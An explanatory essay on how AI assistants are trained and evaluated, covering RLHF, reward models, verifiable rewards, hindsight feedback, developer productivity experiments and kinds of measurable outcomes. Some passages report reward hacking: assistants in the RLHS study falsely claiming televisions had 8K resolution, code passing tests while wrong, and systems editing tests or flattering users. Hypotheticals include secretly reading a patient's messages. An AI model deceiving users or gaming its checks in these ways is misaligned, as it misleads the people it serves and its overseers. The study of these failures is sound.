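# Training and evaluating AI systems on measured outcomes as well as human preferences

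## How AI systems learn from feedback

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn in two phases. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. During post-training, the model answers questions and attempts tasks, and its developers adjust it using feedback on the results. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, which has only been pretrained, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a law on internet gambling. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been post-trained, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

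Most of the feedback that AI systems learn from consists of people's judgements and automatic checks of their answers, usually made before anyone has acted on those answers. Developers could also wait and record what happens next, such as how much money a company saved, how many crashes a self-driving car had, or the blood pressure of a patient who followed the advice. These recorded facts are measured outcomes, and developers can also use them to train or evaluate a model.

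### Policy and reward

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a score. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. It reads the temperature, turns the heater on or off, and receives 1 point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it turns the heater on and off at random. Over many attempts it settles on heating when the room is cold, because that earns more points. The score is called the reward, and the rule that maps each situation to an action, or to a set of probabilities over actions, is called the policy.

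For an assistant, the situation is the user's prompt, the action is the whole answer, and the policy is the model itself. Suppose a user asks how to sleep better. Lambert gives two possible replies. The short one advises a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a dark, quiet bedroom. The long one has headings and separate lists for tonight and for every day. It recommends a fixed wake time, five to ten minutes of morning light, and seeing a clinician if the trouble persists. A real model assigns probability to a vast number of possible texts, but suppose these are the only two, and that the model gives the short answer 60% of the time and the long one 40%. If the short answer earns a reward of 1 and the long one a reward of 2, the average reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4.

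Developers train the model to make the average reward as large as possible. They sample answers, score them, and change the model's parameters so that answers scoring above the average become more likely and those scoring below it less likely. When the model gives the long answer 90% of the time, the average reward is 1.9.

A thermostat's action changes the room, and its next reading reflects the change. The analogy fails for language models in the standard set-up, where, as Lambert describes it, an episode consists of only one prompt, one answer and one reward. This matters a good deal for measured outcomes, because the episode does not include what the user does at bedtime.

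### Training on human preferences

Nobody has a formula for good sleep advice, so the rewards of 1 and 2 can't be calculated directly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns the reward from people's choices.

Developers first train a model to follow instructions by having it imitate good example answers, but imitation has limits. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that there is rarely a single correct response when it comes to tone, politeness or safety, and that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So the developers have the model produce two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks which is better. This mark is called a preference label. Some labelling screens offer a scale of five or eight steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better",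 though developers commonly reduce the rating to a choice between A and B before training on it.

The next step is to train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Developers usually take a language model, remove its last layer and attach a new one that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the numbers to the labels:

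P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

If the long sleep answer scores 2 and the short one 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a labeller picks the long one. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the parameters that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. If the chosen answer scores 1 higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 lower, the loss is 1.31, so training adjusts the scores more when the model ranks a pair wrongly.

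The formula uses only the gap between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would predict the same labels as 2 and 1. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons can therefore identify only differences in reward, and the scale has no natural zero. A high score means that people would tend to choose this answer over the alternatives, but it doesn't show whether any of them was good. Lambert makes the same point about the labels, noting that the chosen answer is often just the less wrong of two wrong answers and that a model can still learn from the pair.

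Once the reward model is trained, the developers use it for reinforcement learning. The policy answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training shifts the policy towards answers that score well. According to Lambert, OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT, which set the pattern, used roughly 10,000 examples for imitation, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Some later methods, such as direct preference optimisation, address the same problem without a separate reward model by adjusting the policy directly on the labelled pairs.

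Left to itself, this last step tends to go wrong. The reward model is an imperfect copy of the labellers' taste, fitted to a limited sample of answers, and a policy that moves far enough from where it started will find texts that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

objective = average reward − β × drift

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is computed by dividing each answer's probability under the current policy by its probability under the starting model, taking the logarithm, and averaging over the answers that the current policy produces. It is zero if the two behave identically. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes drift.

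In the sleep example, moving from 40% to 90% long answers gives a drift of about 0.55. With β at 1, the objective after the move is 1.9 − 0.55 = 1.35, lower than the 1.4 it would be without the move. The objective is highest when the assistant gives the long answer about 64% of the time. With β at 0.1, the penalty for drift is so small that the objective is highest when the assistant gives the long answer almost every time. The same preferences and the same reward model can produce quite different assistants, depending on the β that developers choose.

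The penalty for drift may matter less in practice than its place in textbooks suggests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, applies it at every token to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, gives it a weight of only 0.001. Drift in those runs typically stayed below 100, so the penalty came to less than 0.1 on the reward scale. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.1 corresponds to a 52.5% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. The Anthropic researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

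The best reason to keep the policy close to the starting model is that the reward model's scores become less trustworthy as the policy moves away from it. In the standard recipe, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, the reward model is trained only on labelled answers sampled from the starting model.

### Verifiable rewards

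For some tasks, a short program can score a model's answers in place of a human labeller. Lambert gives the examples of adding all prime numbers below 20 and writing a Python function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. For the arithmetic problem, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with 77. For the coding problem, it runs the function and tests whether inputs of 0, 1 and 10 return 0, 1 and 55. The reward is 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise. A reward that an automatic check computes in this way is called a verifiable reward. Lambert and his colleagues, who coined the term in 2024, first planned to call these "ground truth" rewards. They changed the name because a check doesn't have to contain a single correct answer. Many different programs compute Fibonacci numbers, for example, and the tests accept any of them.

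Mathematics and programming suit this method because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and a machine can check it quickly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, stresses that such checks cost almost nothing to run and give the same score every time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other suitable areas, including formal logic, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games that end in a win or loss.

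Low cost allows models to practice a lot. Lambert describes training runs that go over the same problems hundreds or thousands of times, whereas imitation training would go over its examples once or twice. If the model always solves a problem, or never does, all its attempts earn the same reward and it learns nothing from comparing them. Many teams therefore have the model attempt each problem several times before training and keep only the problems it solves in 20% to 80% of attempts.

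When an exact check provides the reward, there is no reward model to exploit, and many developers of reasoning models have dropped the drift penalty to let the policy explore further. But an exact check can still reward a wrong solution. A function that returns 55 when the input is 10, and otherwise returns its input, passes all three Fibonacci tests but returns the wrong answer for most other inputs.

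*Rate or Fate?* (2026) treats unit tests as noisy instruments and describes them by how often they pass correct programs and how often they pass incorrect ones. The difference between these two rates measures how informative a pass is. Tests that pass 95% of correct programs and 20% of incorrect ones have a difference of 0.75. If the difference is zero, a pass carries no information about correctness. The same two rates can also describe a crash report or a medical test.

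This approach doesn't work for the sleep question. A program could check that the answer mentions caffeine or stays under 200 words, but an answer can pass both checks and still be bad advice. For open-ended requests, developers instead use reward models or another language model acting as judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) classifies language-model judges as a separate kind of reward that can mix objective criteria, such as a correct result, with subjective ones, such as clear reasoning. Developers generally train large models on several kinds of feedback. The last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made verifiable rewards famous in early 2025, combined checked reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences.

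### Training a model and evaluating one

Developers can use preference labels and test results to train a model or to evaluate it. Training uses them to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine the policy, while evaluation records them without changing the weights.

The same mathematics can be used to train models on human preferences and to rank them. On Arena, a public website, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Liu and colleagues observe that such rankings have the same paired-comparison structure as reward modelling. If r is assigned to a whole model instead of a single answer, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the votes into a ranking in which a model that wins 73% of its contests against another scores one point higher. ChatGPT has at times shown users two replies side by side and asked which they prefer. According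 to Lambert, whether such choices are used to train the next model or only to compare the current ones depends on the application.

Far more organisations can evaluate a model by its results than can train it, because evaluation doesn't require access to the weights. A hospital that pays for an assistant can send it questions, log the answers and measure the outcomes, and so can an insurer or a regulator. To train the model, they would need the weights or a service through which the developer adjusts the model for them.

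Training on a set of questions can make them less useful for evaluation, because a good score may then reflect only familiarity with the questions. Tülu 3's developers searched popular open training sets for eight-token sequences that also appeared in test questions. They found that a widely used collection of mathematics problems overlapped with MATH, a standard mathematics test.

A policy can also overfit to a reward model trained on preference labels. In Anthropic's 2022 work, as Lambert recounts it, the researchers split their labels in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained the policy against only one of the models. The policy's scores rose on both models up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, its score kept rising on the model used for training, but the gains no longer carried over to the other model, which the researchers couldn't have seen from the training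 score alone.

The held-back half also consisted of people's opinions about text. Suppose labellers prefer the long sleep answer, the reward model learns that preference, and the policy comes to give that answer nearly every time. Arena voters may well agree with the labellers, but nobody has checked whether anyone slept better. A sleep tracker or a diary might show this two weeks later, and David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, have argued that AI systems should learn much more from signals of that sort. But two weeks is a long wait for one number. Most users will never report back, and those who do may have ignored the advice, or slept badly because of a new baby. What do developers and users gain when feedback comes from what happened after people used a system, and what are the drawbacks?

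## Judging an action and measuring its effects

When a labeller chooses between two answers about sleep, the choice is an opinion given before anyone has followed the advice, whereas a sleep tracker's reading two weeks later is a record made afterwards. Opinions usually come before and records after, but a user can give an opinion after following the advice for two weeks, and a program can record a fact about an answer before anyone has read it. There are therefore four kinds of feedback, since both opinions and records can come before or after someone follows the advice.

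| | Before the consequences | After the consequences |
|---|---|---|
| A person's judgement | Preference label: a labeller picks the better of two sleep answers | Hindsight feedback: a user who followed the advice for two weeks rates it |
| A record | Automatic check: a program confirms that a function returns 55 | Measured outcome: a tracker logs how long the user slept |

### Signals that are hard to place

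An expert who reads a cake recipe and approves of it is judging it before anyone has baked the cake, even if she has baked hundreds of others. Someone who eats a slice and says it tasted good is reporting afterwards. Whether that report is a judgement or a record of the outcome depends on what the recipe was for. If the aim was to please the person eating, their pleasure is the outcome, and asking them is the only practical way to measure it, just as doctors measure pain by asking patients. If the eater adds that the recipe must have been good, that is hindsight feedback, and it may be mistaken, since good butter might explain the taste instead.

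A thumbs-up is a judgement, but its timing is often unclear. One user presses the button after reading some code, and another presses it after running the code for a week. Unless the developers know what each user had done with the code before rating it, they can't tell whether the rating reflects a first impression or experience of using it.

A click is an exact record of a choice a person made based on a headline, before reading the article. It mostly shows what the person expected from the article. For a website that earns money per click, though, the click is the outcome.

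Whether a passed unit test counts as the outcome also depends on what the code is for. The program did run and return 55, and for a student whose homework is to pass the tests, that is the outcome. If a company will use the function to bill its customers, the test is a check made in advance, and the outcome is whether the bills are right.

An AI judge gives opinions, just as the people it replaces do, and those opinions can become part of numbers that look like measurements. METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, collected 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with the coding agent Claude Code. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the analysis compared that estimate with the time people spent. The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. Only the time spent came from a record,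 and the researcher who made the comparison regards the result as a soft upper bound, with the true productivity gain substantially lower.

Simulated outcomes are the hardest to classify. A materials simulator can calculate how much force an alloy will withstand before anyone has made the alloy, and a language model can predict how pleased a customer will be with a television. Neither prediction is a measured outcome. Engineers trust the simulator's prediction to the extent that earlier ones matched real samples. The language model's prediction may also be useful, but it has no comparable history of tests.

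### Silver and Sutton's argument

Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), call the labeller's kind of feedback "prejudgement". They argue that people rate an assistant's actions without seeing the consequences, so the rewards aren't directly grounded in reality. A system trained on those rewards can't discover strategies that its raters undervalue, which usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on its performance. To go far beyond existing human knowledge, it needs grounded rewards, which come from the environment itself. Their examples include resting heart rate and sleep duration for a health assistant, exam results for a language tutor, and carbon dioxide levels for a system that works on global warming.

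The premise about raters fairly describes the standard recipe for RLHF, but an expert's opinion does carry information about past consequences. A doctor who compares two answers about sleep may know how earlier patients fared on similar advice. Her judgement then draws on real outcomes, though from other cases, and it has the least to draw on when the advice is unlike anything she has seen tried, which is the kind of case that matters most to Silver and Sutton.

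The premise about undervalued strategies follows from how reward models learn. Suppose the short answer about sleep helps people more, but labellers choose the long one 73% of the time. The reward model learns to score the long answer 1 point higher, and another million labels would only make that estimate more precise. Training on these scores then makes the AI system less likely to give the more helpful answer.

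A policy can become better than its raters at writing advice, because people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written. Its improvement is limited by what raters can recognise, but that is enough for many everyday requests, such as making an email friendlier. The limit becomes serious when the better answer looks worse to a competent reader, or when nobody can tell which answer is better by reading them.

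Silver and Sutton's best evidence that progress beyond that point requires grounded rewards comes from games and mathematics. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play. AlphaProof began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs, written by mathematicians over many years, and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system. Human raters could not have judged that many proofs, and they didn't need to, because the proving system could check them. AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

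These successes show that a system can learn things its teachers don't know, but they are a special case, because in chess and formal proof a verifiable reward captures everything that matters. Outcomes such as heart rates and exam results come slowly, and many things besides the assistant affect them. Silver and Sutton accept that real consequences take time to observe. A new drug, for example, still needs long trials. They suggest that such delays may naturally slow how fast AI could improve itself.

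Silver and Sutton also say that grounded rewards can come from people. A user might report whether a cake was tasty, how tired exercise left them, or how bad a headache is. They count these reports as grounded because they measure a consequence of what the system did. By their account, then, the main problem with prejudgement is that it comes before the consequences, which supports asking people later at least as much as it supports replacing them with instruments. Their list of grounded signals even includes "likes", which people often give before any consequence has occurred. To choose among these signals, they propose a reward that adapts to each user's goals and feedback, but they concede that this does not guarantee perfect alignment.

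### Foresight and hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *RLHS* that training on early judgements can make a model's advice steadily worse. This is a more serious problem than a ceiling, which would still let a model become as good as its raters' judgement before it stopped improving.

Their explanation starts from what a rating contains. A user who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a conversation hasn't used the product yet, so the rating depends on how she expects the purchase to turn out. Liang and colleagues write the user's true utility as a sum over the steps that follow the conversation:

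U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Each r is how well things go for the user at one step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. Nobody knows U when the conversation ends, but there are two ways to estimate it:

foresight value = average U, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = average U, given what a separate model of the world predicts

The assistant can raise the foresight value by helping the user choose well or by making her too optimistic, because her beliefs depend partly on what it has told her. Suppose she needs a television with 8K resolution, and the one she is considering lacks it. A suitable television is worth 1 to her and an unsuitable one −1. If she thinks this one is equally likely to be suitable or unsuitable, buying it has a foresight value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. If the assistant claims that it has 8K and she becomes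 90% sure, the value rises to 0.8. With a world model that has the television's specification, the estimated value of buying it is −1 in both cases.

The world model can make mistakes too. But developers can leave the conversation out of its input, so the assistant gains nothing from saying things that would mislead it. Liang and colleagues also prove that feedback gets closer to the ideal as evaluators see further ahead. If an evaluator observes N steps of consequences, the error in comparing two policies is at most

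γ^(N+1) × (highest r − lowest r) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and each r between 0 and 1, the total utility can't exceed 10. The bound is 9 at N = 0, which corresponds to ordinary RLHF, so the feedback might reveal almost nothing about the later consequences. The bound falls to about 1.1 at 20 steps and 0.05 at 50. The proof assumes that evaluators see what really happened and choose according to a formula like Bradley and Terry's, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost when a model simulates the consequences.

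Liang and colleagues tested the idea on three kinds of advice: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. In each task, a chatbot has a table listing a price and eight features for each of three options. A television's features might include its resolution and refresh rate. The table sometimes leaves a feature unspecified. The user has a requirement but can't see the table, so she has to ask the chatbot. She then picks one option or none.

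The shopper's true utility depends on her choice. She scores 0 if she chooses nothing and −1 if she chooses an option that fails the requirement. If her choice meets the requirement, her score is the lowest price among the options that meet it, divided by the price she paid. For example, she scores 0.67 if she pays $1,500 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,000.

A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the users in these training experiments. It played the customer, made the choice and compared pairs of conversations. Under immediate feedback, it compared them right after the choice. Under hindsight feedback, it first received a simulated outcome, such as whether the purchase met the requirement. The researchers gathered 11,000 comparisons for each task and used them to train smaller models as assistants.

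Training on immediate feedback increased satisfaction with the assistants but reduced their true utility. The shopping assistant built on Llama-2-7B ended with an average rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average utility of −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase has a utility below zero, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. In one conversation, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

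When the same model was trained with simulated hindsight, its rating was lower, at 0.41, but its utility was +0.18. When a customer asked for 8K, it answered that none of the televisions had it. The pattern was the same for restaurant and course advice. Because the same language model acted as judge under both conditions, the improvement must come from the information the judge had when it compared the conversations. This is good evidence that the timing of the judgment matters, at least when the consequence is as easy to state as a missing feature.

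The simulated outcomes didn't have to be very accurate. Utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the small assistant model simulated them instead of the large one. This result is encouraging, but whether a television meets a stated requirement is about the easiest consequence to simulate. Predicting whether someone will sleep better after giving up coffee is much harder. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would need more elaborate simulations for consequences that unfold in several stages.

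They then tested the shopping assistants on 200 people recruited online. These assistants used a different base model, Llama-3-8B, and were trained with direct preference optimisation. Participants received a requirement, asked the assistant about hidden features, and decided whether to buy. They rated the assistant immediately and again after buyers had learned whether the product was suitable.

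| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' immediate ratings hardly differ, but their later ratings differ clearly. A developer who collected only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to choose the better assistant. This is the part of the work that used human judges, but the products came from a test set, the assistants' replies were written in advance, and the experimenters assigned the requirements. No human feedback went into training either assistant.

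### Developers who believed they were faster

Hindsight worked in the shop because the customer learned a plain fact about the television. It is harder to know whether a tool saved time, even afterwards, because that depends on how long the work would have taken without it. The user never observes this counterfactual.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment at METR that shows how wrong people can be about an action's effects. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip then determined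 whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers completed 246 tasks and reported how long each one took.

The effect is a ratio of average times:

S = (time with AI allowed / time with AI disallowed) − 1

Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut it by 20%. The experiment found that AI had increased their time by an estimated 19%. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning experts 38%.

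The programmers reported the measured times themselves, so both sides of this comparison rely on self-reports. However, they could time a task with a clock, and random assignment let the researchers compare times with and without AI. To estimate how much AI had helped, the programmers had to imagine doing the same work without it. They were reasonable judges of the tasks, since their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, but they misjudged the effect of the tool. The researchers also had video of many sessions. In a detailed analysis of how programmers spent their time, they discarded recordings whose length differed from the reported time by more than 20%.

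AI slowed these programmers down partly because they already knew their code very well. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well have helped. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the study had only 16 participants, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase in completion time is 2% to 39%. The more robust finding is that the programmers' beliefs about the effect differed from the measurements, even though they had every chance to see the consequences.

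The slowdown may already be out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and had 57 programmers, ten of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. According to the raw results that METR (2026) published, AI cut the returning programmers' time by 18% (interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and the new recruits' time by 4% (interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase), and both intervals include zero.

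METR doesn't trust these numbers because people's preferences interfered with the measurement. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one participant completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. The people and tasks that AI would have helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to take part. Programmers who did other work while an AI agent ran also found it hard to say how long a task had taken them.

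METR thinks AI was probably speeding up programmers by early 2026, and that its estimates of the speedup are likely too low. The experiment couldn't show how large the speedup was. It also doesn't show whether programmers have become better at judging the effect, because that would require a reliable measurement to compare with their beliefs.

Opinions are still much easier to collect than measurements. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it quick to do things that weren't worth doing before, such as building a dashboard that nobody needs. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported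 the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two of the questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a much larger estimate from October 2026, when Anthropic employees said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, which was reviewing the company's data, treated this as very weak evidence. The employees had put little effort into their answers, and faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor.

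Comparing two models avoids the problem of participants refusing to work without AI. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants received one of two Anthropic models at random, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had AI and nobody could choose the task, which removes two of the problems that spoiled the earlier experiment. However, the result doesn't show how either model compares with having no AI.

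### What preferences add

Some of the programmers in the 2025 study said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. Rush told Davison for the IBM article *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study doesn't fully explain why people believed they were faster, and that time is only one aspect of productivity. A programmer can reasonably prefer 119 easy minutes of work to 100 tiring ones, as long as she doesn't think the 119 minutes were 80.

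A measured outcome is good or bad only in relation to a goal, which somebody has to supply. In the shopping tasks, Liang and colleagues supplied it when they wrote the rule for utility. The rule counts a suitable television as worse if a cheaper one would have met the requirement, though a real customer might happily pay more for a better picture. Similarly, a blood pressure reading can show that a drug works, but not whether a patient would accept dizziness in return for lower blood pressure. Patients differ on this, so the way to find out is to ask them.

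People also care how an assistant treats them. A kind reply and a contemptuous one might both persuade a patient to take her pill, with the same effect on her blood pressure. A labeller notices the contempt immediately on reading the reply. Developers could try to measure it through its effects, perhaps by recording how many patients stop using the service, but that would be slower and less reliable.

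An outcome measure can also miss violations of people's rights. Suppose the shopping assistant lies about a television's refresh rate, and the customer buys it. If the television has the resolution she required and no suitable one was cheaper, her utility is 1, the same as if the assistant had been honest. A health assistant might get better results by secretly reading a patient's messages to find out what frightens him. Many people would object to being deceived or watched even if they ended up healthier, and a labeller can record that objection in a preference label if they can see what the assistant did.

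Some harms go unrecorded because nobody affected can report them. A landlord's AI assistant might write a letter that frightens a tenant into leaving a flat she had a right to stay in. The landlord's accounts would show higher rent from the next tenant but no record of the harm to the first. A labeller who read the letter could reject it before it was sent. Developers also want an assistant to refuse the most dangerous requests, such as those for instructions for making a poison, before there is any outcome to measure.

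## The kinds of outcome that can be measured

Silver and Sutton expect grounded rewards to be plentiful. They list costs, error rates, hunger, sales, exam results, likes, pain, speed and energy consumption among the quantities a system could learn from. These would provide very different kinds of feedback. An electricity meter can give a reading every second, while an exam result may come once a year, and a "like" can depend on the user's mood.

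### Seven kinds of outcome

The fastest outcomes are the results of running a program. After a coding agent changes some software, for example, a computer runs the project's tests on the new version. Public events, such as election results, take longer to resolve, but anyone can look them up. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to make forecasts, using more than 2,100 resolved questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. User reactions are another kind of outcome. They include clicks, ratings, edits, and whether a programmer accepts or rejects the code that GitHub Copilot suggests.

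Money and time are outcomes that businesses usually track already. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes algorithms that American health systems use to predict how much each patient's care will cost. Failures and accidents include crashes, which an operator of self-driving cars can count per million miles. Health effects include illness, recovery and death, and a hospital could use them to check a model's predictions of whose asthma will get worse. Outcomes can also be physical or laboratory measurements. For example, if an AI system proposes a new alloy, engineers can make a sample and pull it until it breaks to measure its strength.

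The table gives typical values, and individual cases can differ a lot.

| Kind of outcome | Usual delay | Base rate | How easy it is to trace to the system | How easily the system can influence the record | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results of running a program | Seconds to hours | Every run gives a result | Easy | Easily, if it can edit the tests | The developer |
| Public events | Days to years | One answer per question | Easy to score a forecast, though luck plays a large part | Rarely at all | Anyone |
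| User reactions | Seconds to days | Clicks are common, ratings less so | Fairly easy | Easily, by flattering or misleading the user | The company that runs the service |
| Money and time | Days to a year | Nearly every task or purchase | Hard, because many things affect them | Moderately, for example by moving a cost to someone else | Customers, employers and insurers |
| Failures and accidents | Immediate to months | Rare | Often needs an investigation | Moderately, if it writes the logs | Operators, insurers and regulators |
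| Health effects | Days to decades | Readings are common, deaths rare | Hard | Easily for patients' own reports, hardly for blood tests | Patients, hospitals and insurers |
| Physical or laboratory measurements | Minutes to months | Every test gives a result | Easy in a controlled experiment, hard outdoors | Hardly, unless it controls the instrument | The laboratory or plant |

Some outcomes fit more than one kind. A blood sugar reading comes from a laboratory, but it belongs with health effects when the aim is to treat diabetes, because the patient's body determines how long the treatment takes to show a result.

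Base rates can also vary widely within one kind of outcome. The patients that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had nearly five outpatient visits each per year, but only about one hospital stay for every ten patients. A developer who wanted to reduce hospital stays would therefore have far fewer events to learn from than one who wanted to reduce visits. Accidents are rarer still, and a system may need a very large amount of use before its accidents can be counted reliably.

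Public events are unusual because the model normally has no effect on them. *Future-as-Label* (2026), a paper on learning from such events, describes their outcomes as independent of the model. A forecasting model therefore can't raise its score by changing what happens, whereas a shopping assistant can raise its rating by misleading the customer. But the score for a single forecast depends partly on luck, so it is weak evidence of the model's skill. Even if the model's forecasts are perfect, about three in ten of the events it rates at 70% won't happen. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls these outcomes very noisy as well as delayed.

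The last column often determines whether the research is possible. Companies usually keep their algorithms private, so outside researchers have to infer how they work. Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs and scores of the algorithm they studied, along with the patients' later records. They describe this access as a rare opportunity.

### Activity, product and benefit

People can also measure an outcome at several levels. For a coding assistant, the lines of code it helps write are activity, a finished program is a product, and the use someone gets from the program is a benefit. Progress at one level may not lead to equal progress at the next.

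*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much these levels can differ. It combined public records from GitHub, where programmers store and share code, with internal Microsoft data on who used which AI tools. The sample included more than 100,000 developers. The study matched each developer who took up a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared how the two groups' work changed.

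The table shows the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted a tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types. A supervised agent writes and edits whole files while the programmer watches. A commit is a saved set of related changes, a pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

| | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
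|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Agents that work alone added a further 34% to commits. The effects of all three types of tool add up to about 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. The figure for releases leaves out agents that work alone, because they can't publish releases themselves.

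Developers chose when to adopt these tools, and may have adopted them just as they were getting busier. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at two tools without AI. Developers who bought a GitHub subscription with no AI features soon returned to their usual number of commits. Those who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, made 23% more commits, far below the 109% increase for supervised agents. Both tools also had much smaller effects than AI at the other levels. Lines of code are the least trustworthy measure in the table, because coding agents tend to write wordy code.

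Demirer and colleagues' explanation for the shrinking gains is that people still have to review, combine and test the code. In their model, each stage of production needs both the output of the stage before and some human effort, and more of one is a poor substitute for the other. If output at one stage grows by a factor A while the human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage grows by

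(0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. The formula then predicts a factor of 1.54 for files and, after four more stages, 1.09 for releases. The measured factors were 1.51 and 1.10. This close fit is weak evidence for the model, because the researchers chose its two parameters to match these results. Still, the model shows how strong a bottleneck can be, since it predicts only about 9% more releases even with an unlimited supply of code.

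Supervised agents did better, probably because they also help with later stages. Demirer told Eastwood for the MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity* that some remaining bottlenecks are technical tasks that people have to finish because AI isn't good at them.

Counting releases doesn't measure how much people use the software, so the researchers also looked at four large software marketplaces. On Apple's App Store, the number of new apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly level, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings by then rose from about 79% to 86%. New Android apps and new Chrome extensions didn't attract more downloads in total either.

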